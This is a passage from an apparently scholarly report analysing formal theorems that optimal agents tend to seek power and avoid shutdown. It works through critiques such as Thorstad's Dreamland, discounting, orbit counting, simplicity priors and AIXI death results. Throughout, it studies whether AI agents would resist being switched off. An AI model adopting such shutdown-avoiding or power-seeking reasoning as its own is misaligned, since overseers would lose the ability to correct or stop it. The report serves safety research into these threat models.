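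Ofer grants that the blog argument doesn't apply when the agent can lose its ability to influence the environment, because the tree then stops branching at some points. Shutdown is the obvious example. A critic who wants to challenge the shutdown result by counting states has to put the extra states inside shutdown.

### Dreamland

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad replaces the dead end in the eight-state example with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. The theorem that predicted shutdown avoidance now implies that most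 reward functions in each orbit favour Dreamland, or at least that as many favour Dreamland as favour a room.

The effect can be calculated in the three-ending game by replacing the ghost with a Dreamland of N states, in any of which the player can stay forever. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, going left is optimal for a very patient player with probability N/(N + 2). This is 1/3 for one state, 1/2 for two, 4/5 for eight and 98% for 98, although an outside observer would still see a machine that does nothing.

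Thorstad presents the result as a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remedy the threat by providing a Dreamland and teaching agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this response, but he thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. If an agent treats a large network much as it would treat a single state, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

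Turner's reply about the ghost in effect accepts the first option, because he agrees that optimal policies would tend to choose an ending that really contained a vast number of states. But the proposed remedy doesn't follow. Adding states to Dreamland changes the proportion of possible goals that favour it, but an agent that wants only the cherry will go right however many states Dreamland has. Dreamland would attract most agents only if training produced goals that varied as freely over kinds of sheep-counting as over events in the outside world. The original prediction of shutdown avoidance also needs an assumption about which goals training produces, so Thorstad's example gives a reason to doubt that prediction even if nobody would build a Dreamland.

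### Dividing states as goals divide them

The better reply, which builds on the second option, is that counting sheep and counting goats should be one state in the model if no goal under consideration distinguishes between them. Dreamland then has only one ending, and going right is again optimal with probability 2/3.

Research on state abstraction, the practice of merging states to simplify a planning problem, supports part of this reply. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) proves that a planner can merge states in which each action has nearly the same optimal value, plan in the smaller model, and lose only a limited amount of value in the original. The merged states therefore needn't be exactly alike. But a small loss of value can still accompany a large change in behaviour, as with the policies that play dead. Merging true shutdown with a state that has an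 exit would hide whether the agent can leave.

Optimal values also depend on the reward function, so merging states that have equal value under one goal can change the count across its orbit. In the game with eight dream states, merging them seems justified for the goal that gives 1 to the cherry and 0 to everything else, because it treats them all alike. But its orbit also includes a goal that gives 1 to the third dream state and 0 to the other seven. Without merging, the reward can be placed on any of ten endings, of which eight favour going left and two favour going right. Merging Dreamland first leaves three placements, of which one favours left and two favour right.

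The modeller must therefore decide which states to merge before forming the orbit, and the decision must suit every goal in the count. If the agent receives identical inputs throughout Dreamland, any reward function defined on those inputs gives all of Dreamland's states the same reward, so the modeller can merge them. But an agent that can distinguish five sheep from six has separate states for them. Merging those states requires assuming that training is unlikely to produce goals that depend on the number of sheep. That seems very plausible, but it is an assumption about goals that does not follow from the theorem.

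Thorstad concludes that once we discuss how agents value states, we lose access to most of Turner and colleagues' results. This goes too far. After the merger, Dreamland is an ordinary terminal state and the theorem applies to the smaller environment without any change to its proof. The result does lose its independence from assumptions about what agents care about, because different mergers give different answers. For a very patient player and independent, identically distributed rewards, the answers are these:

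| Distinctions that goals can draw | Endings on the left | Endings on the right | Probability that right is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dream state; cherry and apple | 8 | 2 | 1/5 |
| Dreamland as a whole; cherry and apple | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Dreamland as a whole; fruit as a whole | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last row shows that the reply can also weaken the case for power-seeking. If goals don't distinguish between the cherry and the apple, the two count as one option and the advantage of going right disappears. A defender of the theorem who merges states inside shutdown because goals don't distinguish between them has to do the same for states outside it.

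In Pac-Man, if the goals under consideration don't depend on how the maze looked when the player died, the thousands of "game over" screens count as one ending, which the player can reach by going left or by any other route. Corollary 6.14 then shows that optimal players tend to avoid the ghost only if there is also some state in which the player can stay alive forever.

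## How the discount rate changes the result

Most of the probabilities so far are for a very patient player, who loses almost nothing by spending a step at the fork. A less patient player loses more by spending that step, and the loss can cancel the advantage of having two endings to choose from.

The utilities are again 10, 5 and 0, and the start and the fork have utility 0. The fruits give reward one step later than the ghost, so going right is optimal when γ times the better fruit's utility exceeds the ghost's. If the ghost has utility 5, this requires γ to be above 1/2. Going right is therefore optimal for four of the six assignments when γ is above 1/2, and for two when it is below.

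### Only the next state matters

Reward depends on the state, and the agent can't change the state it is already in, so every policy would be equally good if γ were exactly 0. Turner and colleagues therefore define the γ = 0 case as the limit as γ approaches 0. An optimal agent then moves to whichever next state has the highest reward and uses later rewards only to break ties.

If rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the ghost and the fork are equally likely to have the higher reward, so left and right are each optimal with probability 1/2. Turner proves in his thesis that in every deterministic environment, all the actions at a state are equally likely to be optimal at γ = 0, regardless of the options beyond the next state.

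This depends on the actions having deterministic results. Suppose one action leads to state A, another to state B, and a third to B or C with equal probability. With uniform rewards, the first action is optimal with probability 5/12, the second with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ because the third action's result is random, not because some actions keep more options open.

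At γ = 0, a state's POWER is the average, over goals, of the best expected reward available at the next step. With uniform rewards, the fork still has a POWER of 2/3 and the ghost 1/2. Going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left, although it is no more likely to be optimal.

Options that give a short-sighted agent POWER can also be worthless to a patient one. Turner proves that at γ = 0, if nearby actions have deterministic results, the action that seeks the most POWER leads to the state with the most immediate successors, even if those successors all lead to the same place. For example, one hall might have three doors, each opening on a passage to the same final room, while another has two doors to separate final rooms. With rewards drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the first hall has POWER 3/4 − γ/4 and the second has 2/3. The first therefore has more POWER when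 γ is below 1/3 and less when it is above.

### Between the two extremes

At γ = 1, only the long-run average reward matters, and theorem 6.13 applies to any two sets of final cycles that meet its conditions, however long the agent takes to reach them. For γ between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues have only proposition 6.9, which requires the options to match step for step. The three-ending game doesn't meet that requirement, but it is small enough to calculate directly.

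Turner's thesis includes an example of the same shape, in which one action leads to an ending, a state where the agent stays, and the other leads to a junction with two endings beyond it. If every state's reward is an independent uniform draw, including the junction's, the single ending is optimal with probability (3 − γ)/6 and each of the two beyond the junction with probability (3 + γ)/12. Going right in the three-ending game is therefore optimal with probability (3 + γ)/6. This probability rises from 1/2 at γ = 0 to 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and 2/3 at γ = 1.

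The formula follows from comparing per-step values. Going left is worth the ghost's reward. Going right is worth (1 − γ) times the fork's reward plus γ times the better fruit's reward. The average value of going right is therefore (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or (3 + γ)/6. Because the ghost's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range is the number itself. The average is therefore also the probability that going right is worth more.

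Turner uses the example to show that the kind of reward distribution matters. If each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ties are shared equally, the single ending has probability 10/24 and the others 7/24 each, so right wins with probability 7/12 for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

These are averages over a distribution, and the tendency can fail in a particular orbit. Suppose the five states of the game have the rewards 0, 0.95, 0.998, 0.999 and 1 in some order. By direct count, left is optimal in 66 of the 120 orders at γ = 0.9, and right is optimal in the other 54. The fork's reward has a weight of one tenth in the per-step value of going right, so left is optimal in all 24 orders that put the 0 at the fork. Even 0.95 at the fork makes left optimal whenever the ghost has one of the top three rewards. At γ = 0.99, right is optimal in 70 orders and left in 50, and the split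 reaches 80 to 40 as γ approaches 1.

Knowing the results at discount rates of 0 and 1 doesn't determine the results in between either. In another of Turner's small environments, two actions are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are uniformly distributed. If high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below x is x², one of the actions is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, where γ is the discount rate. This probability is 1/2 at γ = 0 and γ = 1, but about 0.54 at γ = 0.5.

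### How far the result at γ = 1 extends

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is a Lipschitz continuous function of γ, including at γ = 1, which means that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in γ. So if one action seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does at all values close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment and the distribution of goals.

The continuity of POWER does not determine which action is optimal. Turner and colleagues leave the connection between average-optimal behaviour and optimal behaviour at γ near 1 to future work. The two can differ. In the choice between college and trade school, going to trade school first is average-optimal under every goal, but its probability of being optimal falls from 1 to about 1/3 as soon as γ drops below 1.

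Turner's thesis partly closes this gap by proving that, for a continuous distribution over goals, the optimality probability of any set of visit distributions changes continuously with γ. The thesis defines this probability at γ = 1 as the limit from below, which avoids the jump in the college example. When two actions lead to separate sets of cycles, an action that is strictly more likely to be optimal in this limit is therefore also more likely to be optimal for γ slightly below 1.

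For a single goal, the optimal policy can change only finitely many times as γ rises. Turner shows that in an environment with n states, the order of two visit distributions by value can switch at most 2n − 1 times. Since an orbit contains finitely many goals, there is a value of γ beyond which none of their optimal policies change.

However, no single value of γ works for all orbits. Turner illustrates this with a goal that gives a reward of 1 for a later state and slightly less for an earlier one. In the three-ending game, if the reward is 1 for the cherry, 0 for the fork and the apple, and anything between γ and 1 for the ghost, the player goes left, although a more patient player would go right. The same approach can reproduce the 66-to-54 vote at any γ between 1/2 and 1, but the second-lowest reward has to be above γ and the top three have to be close enough together. So the orbit majority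 that holds for average-optimal players in this game fails for some goals at every fixed γ below 1.

### Proofs and conjectures about discounting

Turner proves an exact test for whether some goal's best first move in a deterministic environment depends on γ. In essence, the test requires that the agent could face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The start of the three-ending game passes because the fork leads to the cherry, which neither the start nor the ghost can reach in one step.

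He then considers deterministic environments in which every visit distribution is the only optimal one for some goal, with rewards drawn independently from one continuous distribution. He proves that if no goal's optimal policy changes with the discount rate, all actions at a state are equally likely to be optimal. Unequal odds in these environments therefore require a trade-off between sooner and later rewards. He conjectures that the result holds without the condition on visit distributions, and that if the odds are unequal at one discount rate, they are unequal at almost all of them.

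Another conjecture is that the ranking of visit distributions by optimality probability stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Turner presents the corresponding result for POWER as proved, but the proof has a gap. Turner infers from continuity that the difference in POWER between two states changes sign only finitely often, although a continuous function can change sign infinitely often.

The three-ending game is a counterexample to one of his smaller conjectures, which is that if some goals have a best policy that depends on γ, almost all goals do. Going right is best at every γ whenever the ghost has a lower reward than the fork and both fruits, which is true for a quarter of goals if rewards are independent and uniform.

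### A longer wait for the fruit

Discounting reduces the value of a reward more the farther away it is. In an example made for this report, the ghost is one step away and the two fruits are k steps away, along a corridor that forks just before them. The corridor and the fork give no reward, and the three endings have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Going left is worth γ/(1 − γ) times the ghost's reward, and going right is worth γᵏ/(1 − γ) times the better fruit's. Right is therefore optimal when the ghost's reward is less than γ^(k−1) times the better fruit's. Since the better fruit averages 2/3, this has probability

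(2/3) γ^(k−1)

For k = 10, the probability is 0.61 at γ = 0.99 and 0.46 at γ = 0.96, so a small drop in γ reverses the tendency. It reverses whenever γ^(k−1) falls below 3/4. A player with γ = 0.99 tends to go right only if the fruits are at most 29 steps away. With γ = 0.9, the limit is three steps.

The reversal requires a difference in delay as well as impatience. If the ghost were also k steps away, at the end of a corridor without rewards, going right would be optimal with probability 2/3 at every γ above 0. Turner also proves that in a deterministic environment, a goal that rewards only one state has the same optimal policy at every discount rate, which is to reach that state as quickly as possible and spend as much time there as possible. For example, a player who wants only the cherry goes right however long the corridor is.

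The assumption that the wait pays nothing is also essential. If each state in the corridor has its own independent uniform reward, the probability that right is optimal becomes

1/2 + γ^(k−1)/6

If each step along the corridor carries its own reward, the probability of going right never falls below 1/2. An impatient player chooses mainly between the ghost and the first few steps of the corridor, and neither has an advantage on average. A long wait therefore removes the tendency to go right but doesn't create a tendency to go left. Which version is the better model depends on whether an agent's goal gives weight to what it does on the way. A goal that concerns only final results, such as a finished building, is closer to the version where the player waits without reward.

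POWER follows the same pattern. Turner proves that a stretch with no choices brings a state's POWER closer to the average reward, and a longer stretch brings it closer still. With uniform rewards everywhere, the first corridor state for k = 10 has POWER 1/2 + γ⁸/6, which is always more than the ghost's 1/2. If the wait gives no reward, that state's POWER is (2/3)γ⁸. At γ = 0.96 this is about 0.48, less than the ghost's 1/2.

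### Whether shutdown pays once or for ever

In all these calculations the ghost, like any terminal state in the model, keeps giving reward after the player reaches it. A machine's goal can therefore give lasting value to being switched off. The impatient player in the corridor example goes left because the ghost's stream of reward starts sooner.

Suppose instead that the ghost pays once, when the player meets it, and that nothing afterwards counts. The fruits still pay for ever. Going left is now worth γ times the ghost's reward, without the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 25 at γ = 0.96. The result for k = 10 changes completely:

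| γ | Ghost pays for ever, wait pays nothing | Ghost pays for ever, wait pays like other states | Ghost pays once, wait pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.65 | more than 0.999 |
| 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

*Probability that going right is optimal, with uniform rewards between 0 and 1.*

If the fruits also gave a reward only once, the factor 1/(1 − γ) would disappear from both sides and the results would match the first column. The last column shows near-certainty because it compares a single reward with an endless series of rewards.

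The result also depends on rewards being positive. Suppose the endings' rewards are uniform between −1 and 1 and shutdown is followed by zeros. For a quarter of goals, both fruits have negative rewards, and a very patient player chooses shutdown because only shutdown stops the losses. If all rewards are negative, a sufficiently patient player always chooses shutdown.

In the original model, adding the same amount to every state's reward never changes the optimal policy, because the agent collects the extra amount at every step wherever it is. But if the reward after shutdown is fixed at 0, adding a constant to the other rewards can turn an agent that seeks shutdown into one that avoids it.

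The swap argument doesn't cover the one-payment version either. One can build that version by adding a blank state after the ghost that has a reward of 0 forever, but a relabelling would move that 0 to another state and give the blank state some other reward. Keeping the blank state at 0 requires restricting the set of goals, so the strong tendency to avoid shutdown in the last column depends on an assumption that the original theorems don't make.

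### POWER on a grid

Numerical work on grids shows how patience changes where an agent has the most POWER. Researchers draw many reward functions at random, find each state's optimal value under each function, and average the values for each state. By Turner's bound on the sampling error, about 18,500 draws are enough to estimate a state's POWER to within 0.01 with 95% probability when rewards are between 0 and 1.

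On a three-by-three grid, an agent that can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell has three options in a corner, four at an edge and five in the centre. With uniform rewards, POWER at γ = 0 is n/(n + 1) in a cell with n options, which gives 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. In a maze, it is 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 where three passages meet. Values computed for a maze at γ = 0.01 follow this pattern, and junctions of the same kind have about the same POWER wherever they are.

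At γ = 0.99, the highest POWER values lie instead in a few cells near the middle of the maze, from which every other cell is fairly close. One junction is at least ten steps from the far corner, and another with the same number of exits is at most seven steps from any cell. The two have about the same POWER at γ = 0.01, but the second has more at γ = 0.99. In larger and more irregular grids, POWER also has many local peaks for short-sighted agents (low γ) and a few central ones for patient agents (high γ).

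The maps show which cells rank highest in POWER but not how much an agent would lose by being elsewhere, so they don't show that patient agents have more reason to compete for a few powerful positions. Every move on such a grid can be undone, and a patient agent loses little by walking to a better cell, so the differences in POWER must shrink as γ approaches 1. Turner proves that at γ = 1 POWER is the same in every state if the agent can get from any state to any other. On the three-by-three grid it approaches 9/10 everywhere, and at γ = 0.99 the centre and a corner, which are two steps apart, differ by at most 0.02.

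### Other ways of weighting time

The theorems assume a single γ, but the corridor example can be recalculated for other weightings by replacing γ^(k−1) in the formula with the share of the ghost's total weight that remains once the player reaches the fruits.

A fixed horizon has much the same effect as a discount rate. If the player counts the next T steps equally and ignores everything after them, and the fruits are ten steps away, the share is (T − 9)/T. Right is optimal with probability 0.61 when T is 100 and 0.47 when T is 30. The tendency reverses when T is below 36.

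Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has a weight such as 1/(1 + t), which falls quickly at first and slowly later. Over a horizon of 100 steps, right is optimal with probability 0.36, because the first few steps carry much of the weight. But the weights of distant steps add up without limit, so the probability approaches 2/3 as the horizon grows. It passes 1/2 only at a horizon of about 3,400 steps.

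Such an agent may also come to prefer a different plan, because the relative weights of two future rewards change as they get closer. The plan that looks best at the start may no longer look best halfway along the corridor, so if the player can turn back, that plan doesn't determine where the player ends up.

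## Which reward functions are counted, and how

Most of the probabilities so far, including those for the corridor, assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. This assumption gives definite numbers, such as the 2/3 probability of going right in the three-ending game. It also excludes almost everything a forecaster might know about an agent's goal, because it makes every state equally likely to have a high reward and rules out any tendency for similar states to have similar rewards.

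### From independent rewards to orbits

The first version of Turner's theory needed this assumption, and Turner spent about half a year looking for a way around it. The proof already contained a solution, because the swap that turns the narrow options into some of the wide ones works on any goal. One can therefore compare each goal with its own rearrangements, without assuming a distribution over goals.

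Suppose a forecaster thinks a very patient player wants to reach just one ending, with a 90% chance that it is the ghost and a 5% chance each for the cherry and the apple. The result for independent rewards doesn't cover this belief, but the orbit result does. Permuting only the three endings gives three versions of the belief, one for each ending that could have the 90%. In two of them, the player goes right with probability 95%. In the third, the forecaster's actual belief, the player goes right with probability 10%. The orbit majority holds by two to one, even though the forecaster should expect the player to go left.

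Orbit theorems do cover goals that a theorem about uniform draws can miss. Goals that reward a single state have probability zero when every reward is drawn uniformly, so such a theorem would still be true if all of those goals favoured shutdown. An orbit theorem rules this out because it applies separately to single-state goals, to goals whose rewards are all nearly equal, and to any other kind of goal that can be defined by listing the reward values without saying which state gets which. To avoid the tendency, a designer therefore has to control which states get which rewards.

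### A count and a probability

An orbit majority is a count that weights every member of an orbit equally, which Turner and colleagues concede may be unrealistic. It doesn't give the probability that an agent goes right, which is the sum of the probabilities of the goals that favour going right. For the utilities 10, 5 and 0, four of the six assignments favour going right. The probability is 4/6 if the assignments are equally likely, and otherwise it can be anything from 0 to 1.

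A weaker conclusion survives some inequality. Each assignment that puts the 10 on the ghost has two partners, which one gets by swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's. Suppose no such assignment is more than k times as likely as either of its partners. Then the probability of going right is at least

2/(2 + k)

This is 2/3 when k is 1, 1/2 when k is 2 and 1/6 when k is 10. With n endings on the right instead of two, the bound becomes n/(n + k). With a thousand endings on the right, going right would still be at least as likely as going left even if designers produced each ghost-favouring goal a thousand times as often as any one of its partners. But the bound is useless if designers would never produce the partners.

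### The objection from permuted goals

Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that facts about permuted goals are "motivationally inert". He imagines an agent in the eight-state environment whose reward is 3 at the dead end, 2 at each of the two states beyond the left gate, 1 at each of the two beyond the right gate, and 0 elsewhere. This agent shuts itself down. It would go right if the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, and most rearrangements would also lead it away from the dead end. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the other possible arrangements don't influence its choice.

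The theorems hold even for a single known reward function, but Thorstad's objection is strongest in that case. Someone who knows the reward function can work out the best action directly, and counting how many of its rearrangements favour each action adds nothing to the prediction. Rohin Shah made a similar point in a summary of the theorems. A supermarket offers more kinds of goods than a shop that sells only books and video games, so one can turn any goal that favours the shop into one that favours the supermarket, but this is little help in predicting where a shopper will go if we already know they want a book.

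Counting rearranged goals matters only if the agent could easily have had a different goal. Thorstad takes the argument to be that a shutdown-seeking agent is lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the rearranged goals. He replies with an example in which he could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. It isn't plausible that he could easily have had the two values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder as options, with still lower values, raises the share of arrangements that favour a crime from one half to three quarters, but does little to make him more likely to commit one.

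The example is a good reason not to judge an agent's character by counting bad options, but it is weaker evidence about machines than about people. We know a lot about the values people tend to acquire from an ordinary upbringing, whereas Thorstad has to assume that a superintelligent agent would have enough capacity for moral learning, and good enough training data, to acquire comparable values. Whether the agent would acquire them depends on which goals training selects, and Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training.

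### How symmetric the uncertainty is

Turner and colleagues give two reasons why a forecaster may be unsure of an agent's goal. The forecaster may know the environment but not the exact reward, since developers often add rewards to speed up learning or encourage exploration. Or the forecaster may be considering future systems whose details are not yet settled. Turner and colleagues accept that forecasters have some information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that it may be hard to specify reward functions in an orbit that don't give an incentive for harmful power-seeking.

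This kind of uncertainty is far from symmetric. Someone who doesn't know the size of a bonus is unsure about a modest change to a goal, whereas an orbit gives equal weight to a goal with the best and worst endings swapped.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the designer of a very patient player intends one ending to have a reward of 1 and the other two to have 0, but each reward comes out wrong by an independent error. The errors are uniform between −e and e. The probability that going right is optimal is then:

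| Largest error, e | Designer intends the ghost | Designer intends the cherry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Without limit | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The probability of going right is close to the symmetric case's 2/3 only when the errors are so large that the designer's intention has little effect. If the designer intends the ghost, the errors must be about three times as large as the intended reward for going right to be as likely as going left. With errors of up to 1, the probability of going right stays below 1/2 however many fruit endings there are, and with errors below 0.5 it stays at 0.

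The last column shows that asymmetry can also strengthen the tendency. Most tasks that people build machines for require the machine to keep running. A machine with roughly the intended goal would therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown, but that reason would come from the task and would not depend on how many other goals the machine might have had.

### Weighting goals by simplicity

In the forum discussions of the theorems, ofer, the user who proposed the unread blog, suggested giving more weight to the goals that real AI systems are more likely to have, which would probably favour simpler ones. A simplicity prior favours simpler goals by weighting each one by 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each additional bit halves the weight.

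The weights depend on the programming language. Suppose there are only three goals, to reach the ghost, the cherry or the apple, and a language encodes them as 0, 10 and 11. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so going right has probability 1/2. If the language gives the cherry the short code instead, going right has probability 3/4.

Turner proves that a simplicity prior can't remove power-seeking goals altogether. For any program that specifies a goal favouring the narrow side, a slightly longer program can search through the possible swaps until it finds one that meets the conditions of the theorem, then apply it to the goal. If this takes c extra bits, the power-seeking goals together have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of the goals that favour the narrow side, or about a thousandth for 10 bits. The extra code has to include a description of the environment, which an early version of the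 argument left out, so the bound gets weaker as environments get more complex. Turner expects the true weight to be much higher, because many different swaps would work and some power-seeking goals have short programs of their own.

But the same reasoning also works in reverse. In the three-ending game, the swap that turns a ghost-favouring goal into a cherry-favouring one also turns it back, with the same number of extra bits. The ghost-favouring goals therefore have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of the cherry-favouring ones. When c is small, neither group can be negligible, but the argument doesn't show which has more weight.

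One participant proposed comparing power-seeking goals with goals that match human values. Human values are presumably complicated, so under a simplicity prior even a weak bound might make power-seeking goals much more probable than well-aligned ones. Turner thought the conclusion plausible but saw a problem with the argument, because the simplest reward function is probably a constant, which makes every action optimal and stays the same however its rewards are rearranged. The comparison also treats the two groups of goals as separate, although keeping options open might also be optimal for a goal that matches human values.

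Turner also replied to ofer that POWER and optimality probability are defined for any distribution over goals, so one can calculate them with a simplicity prior. That is true, but the results then depend on both the prior and the environment, and an orbit majority can't replace the calculation.

### What goals are about

Whether most goals favour survival can depend on what a goal assigns value to. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player has five possible first moves (up, down, left, right and jump). Suppose that every move except down is fatal. If a goal is a ranking of the five moves, four-fifths of the rankings put a fatal move first. If a goal is instead a ranking of the screens the player might see 1,000 steps later, most goals favour going down, because a living player can bring about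 many more screens than a dead one.

Turner extends the comparison to an agent that watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. One possible first move ends the agent's control over the image. In a small version that is easy to count, the image has four white pixels, and the agent begins by choosing whether to stop or continue. If it continues, it flips one pixel at each of the next ten steps. If it stops, the image stays white and shows a "stopped" mark, and the agent's next ten actions have no effect.

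After ten flips the number of black pixels is even, which allows eight final images. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to choose the ten flips, and each gives a different sequence of images. If every item that a goal can value has an independent reward from the same continuous distribution, the results are:

| What a goal assigns value to | Possibilities after stopping | Possibilities after continuing | Probability that continuing is strictly better |
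|---|---|---|---|
| Number of black pixels at the end | 1 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Final image, including the mark | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Whole sequence of images | 1 | 1,048,576 | more than 0.999999 |
| Whole sequence of actions and images | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1/2 |

In the first row, continuing is never worse than stopping, because an agent that continues can still finish with no black pixels. The second row resembles the theorems about patient agents, whose average reward depends only on where they end up. Goals over whole sequences of images produce a far stronger tendency to continue, because an agent that continues can produce over a million different sequences. Turner infers from this that a randomly chosen goal over sequences of observations might be far more dangerous than a randomly chosen reward function over states.

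The tendency disappears in the last row. A stopped agent can still go through over a million sequences of actions, and each may be valuable for its own sake even though it has no effect. One can pair every history that begins with stopping with one that begins with continuing. Exchanging their values turns every goal that favours continuing into one that favours stopping, and vice versa, so every orbit contains equally many of each. Turner compares optimal behaviour under such goals to random twitching.

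This puts extra states inside shutdown, which the unread blog could not do. It works only because the stopped agent keeps choosing actions, so the way shutdown is modelled matters as much here as the range of goals. If stopping also ended the sequence of actions, there would be one history after stopping and over a million after continuing, and the strong tendency in the third row would return.

Turner's proof that the tendency disappears covers only deterministic environments, though he doubts that randomness in the environment would restore it in any interesting way. He also doesn't think that real agents will act at random. The goals that people want to give a machine are highly structured, and few of them assign separate values to different series of useless button presses, so he expects the tendency to return in practice. That expectation is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement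 about which goals are realistic, and counting over all goals was meant to avoid such judgements.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study goals over whole histories in a more general setting, starting from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI normally maximises a sum of rewards, but Wyeth and Hutter let it maximise a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, which may be infinitely long.

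With infinite histories, some goals have no optimal policy to count. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing it eventually is better than never pressing it, but waiting one more step is always better. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring utility functions to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of a history must nearly determine its utility. The original theorems avoid the problem because their environments are finite and their goals assign rewards to states.

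### Goals built from a few features

Developers often define rewards through a few measurable features. In Turner and Tadepalli's version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the features are the numbers of keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end, and a goal gives each kind of item a fixed weight. A player who stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. A player who explores three more rooms can also finish with a sword, with or without the key.

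Turner and Tadepalli assume that all the weights are positive and different. They argue that if a learning algorithm keeps the player in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make the player leave. But an optimal player would leave without the swap, because a key and a sword together are worth more than a key alone. Leaving is best under every goal they allow, so their conclusion follows from the assumption that items are good to have.

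If weights can also be negative, leaving is strictly better only when the sword's weight is positive. When positive and negative weights are equally likely, leaving is strictly better for half of all goals and makes no difference for the other half.

Orbits also pose a problem for feature-based goals, because rearranging the rewards of individual screens can produce a goal that no set of item weights can match. For example, a key might be worth 2 points when the player stands on a ladder and nothing anywhere else. Turner acknowledges that rearrangements may not preserve the feature-based structure, in which case developers may have no practical way to express them. If developers can set only the item weights, a forecaster who wants to know what they might produce should count only those weights.

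### Positive and negative rewards

When the reward after shutdown is fixed at 0, as in the corridor example where the ghost gives a reward only once, the sign of the other rewards matters. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an agent with this zero reward built in.

The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent has died and so receives no observation. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. No designer has to choose this 0, because the agent adds up rewards over the observations it expects to receive, and death contributes none.

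They then prove two results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a nonzero value, the agent won't take an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst.

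If the reward for death is fixed at 0, the number of options matters only when the signs of the other rewards can differ. Suppose the ghost in the three-ending game is worth 0, and each of n endings on the right independently has a 1% chance of a positive reward and a 99% chance of a negative one. For a very patient player, going right is then optimal with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.02 for two endings but more than 0.9999 for a thousand, even though most of the rewards are negative.

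Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that such an agent would also be dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

Each time AIXI survives a step that might have killed it, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, because only its own death could correct this belief. In the long run, with certainty or near-certainty, its estimate of the risk on the path it follows falls to zero, whatever the true risk is. It may still believe that other actions would kill it.

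The value of 0 also depends on how one interprets the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death, and they propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next. Under this interpretation, an agent can make decisions by assuming the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is an endless series of zeros, so the agent values its policies as it would if the missing probability meant death.

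If 0 is not a possible reward, the two readings can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a risky one that gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, so always taking the safe action has a value of 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risky action has a value of 2/3, so the safe policy is better. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, so always taking the risky action has a value of 4/3 and is the better policy.

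## Agents that do not choose optimally

The proofs so far assume an agent that always finds the best policy for its goal, which learned systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that most goals can still lead an agent to choose from the larger set of options, even if it doesn't choose optimally. The result requires only that changing the agent's goal can move its choice from the smaller set to the larger one, a property they call retargetability.

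### Retargetability

The definition covers any procedure that takes a parameter and produces a choice. The parameter can be a utility function, the reward function used in training, or a number. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in the set A when its parameter is θ. In the three-ending game, A contains the ghost, and a second set, B, contains the cherry and the apple.

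A procedure is retargetable from A to B if applying a single permutation to θ makes B more likely than A whenever p(A | θ) is greater than p(B | θ). For an optimal player, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's does this, because a player who wanted the ghost now wants the cherry.

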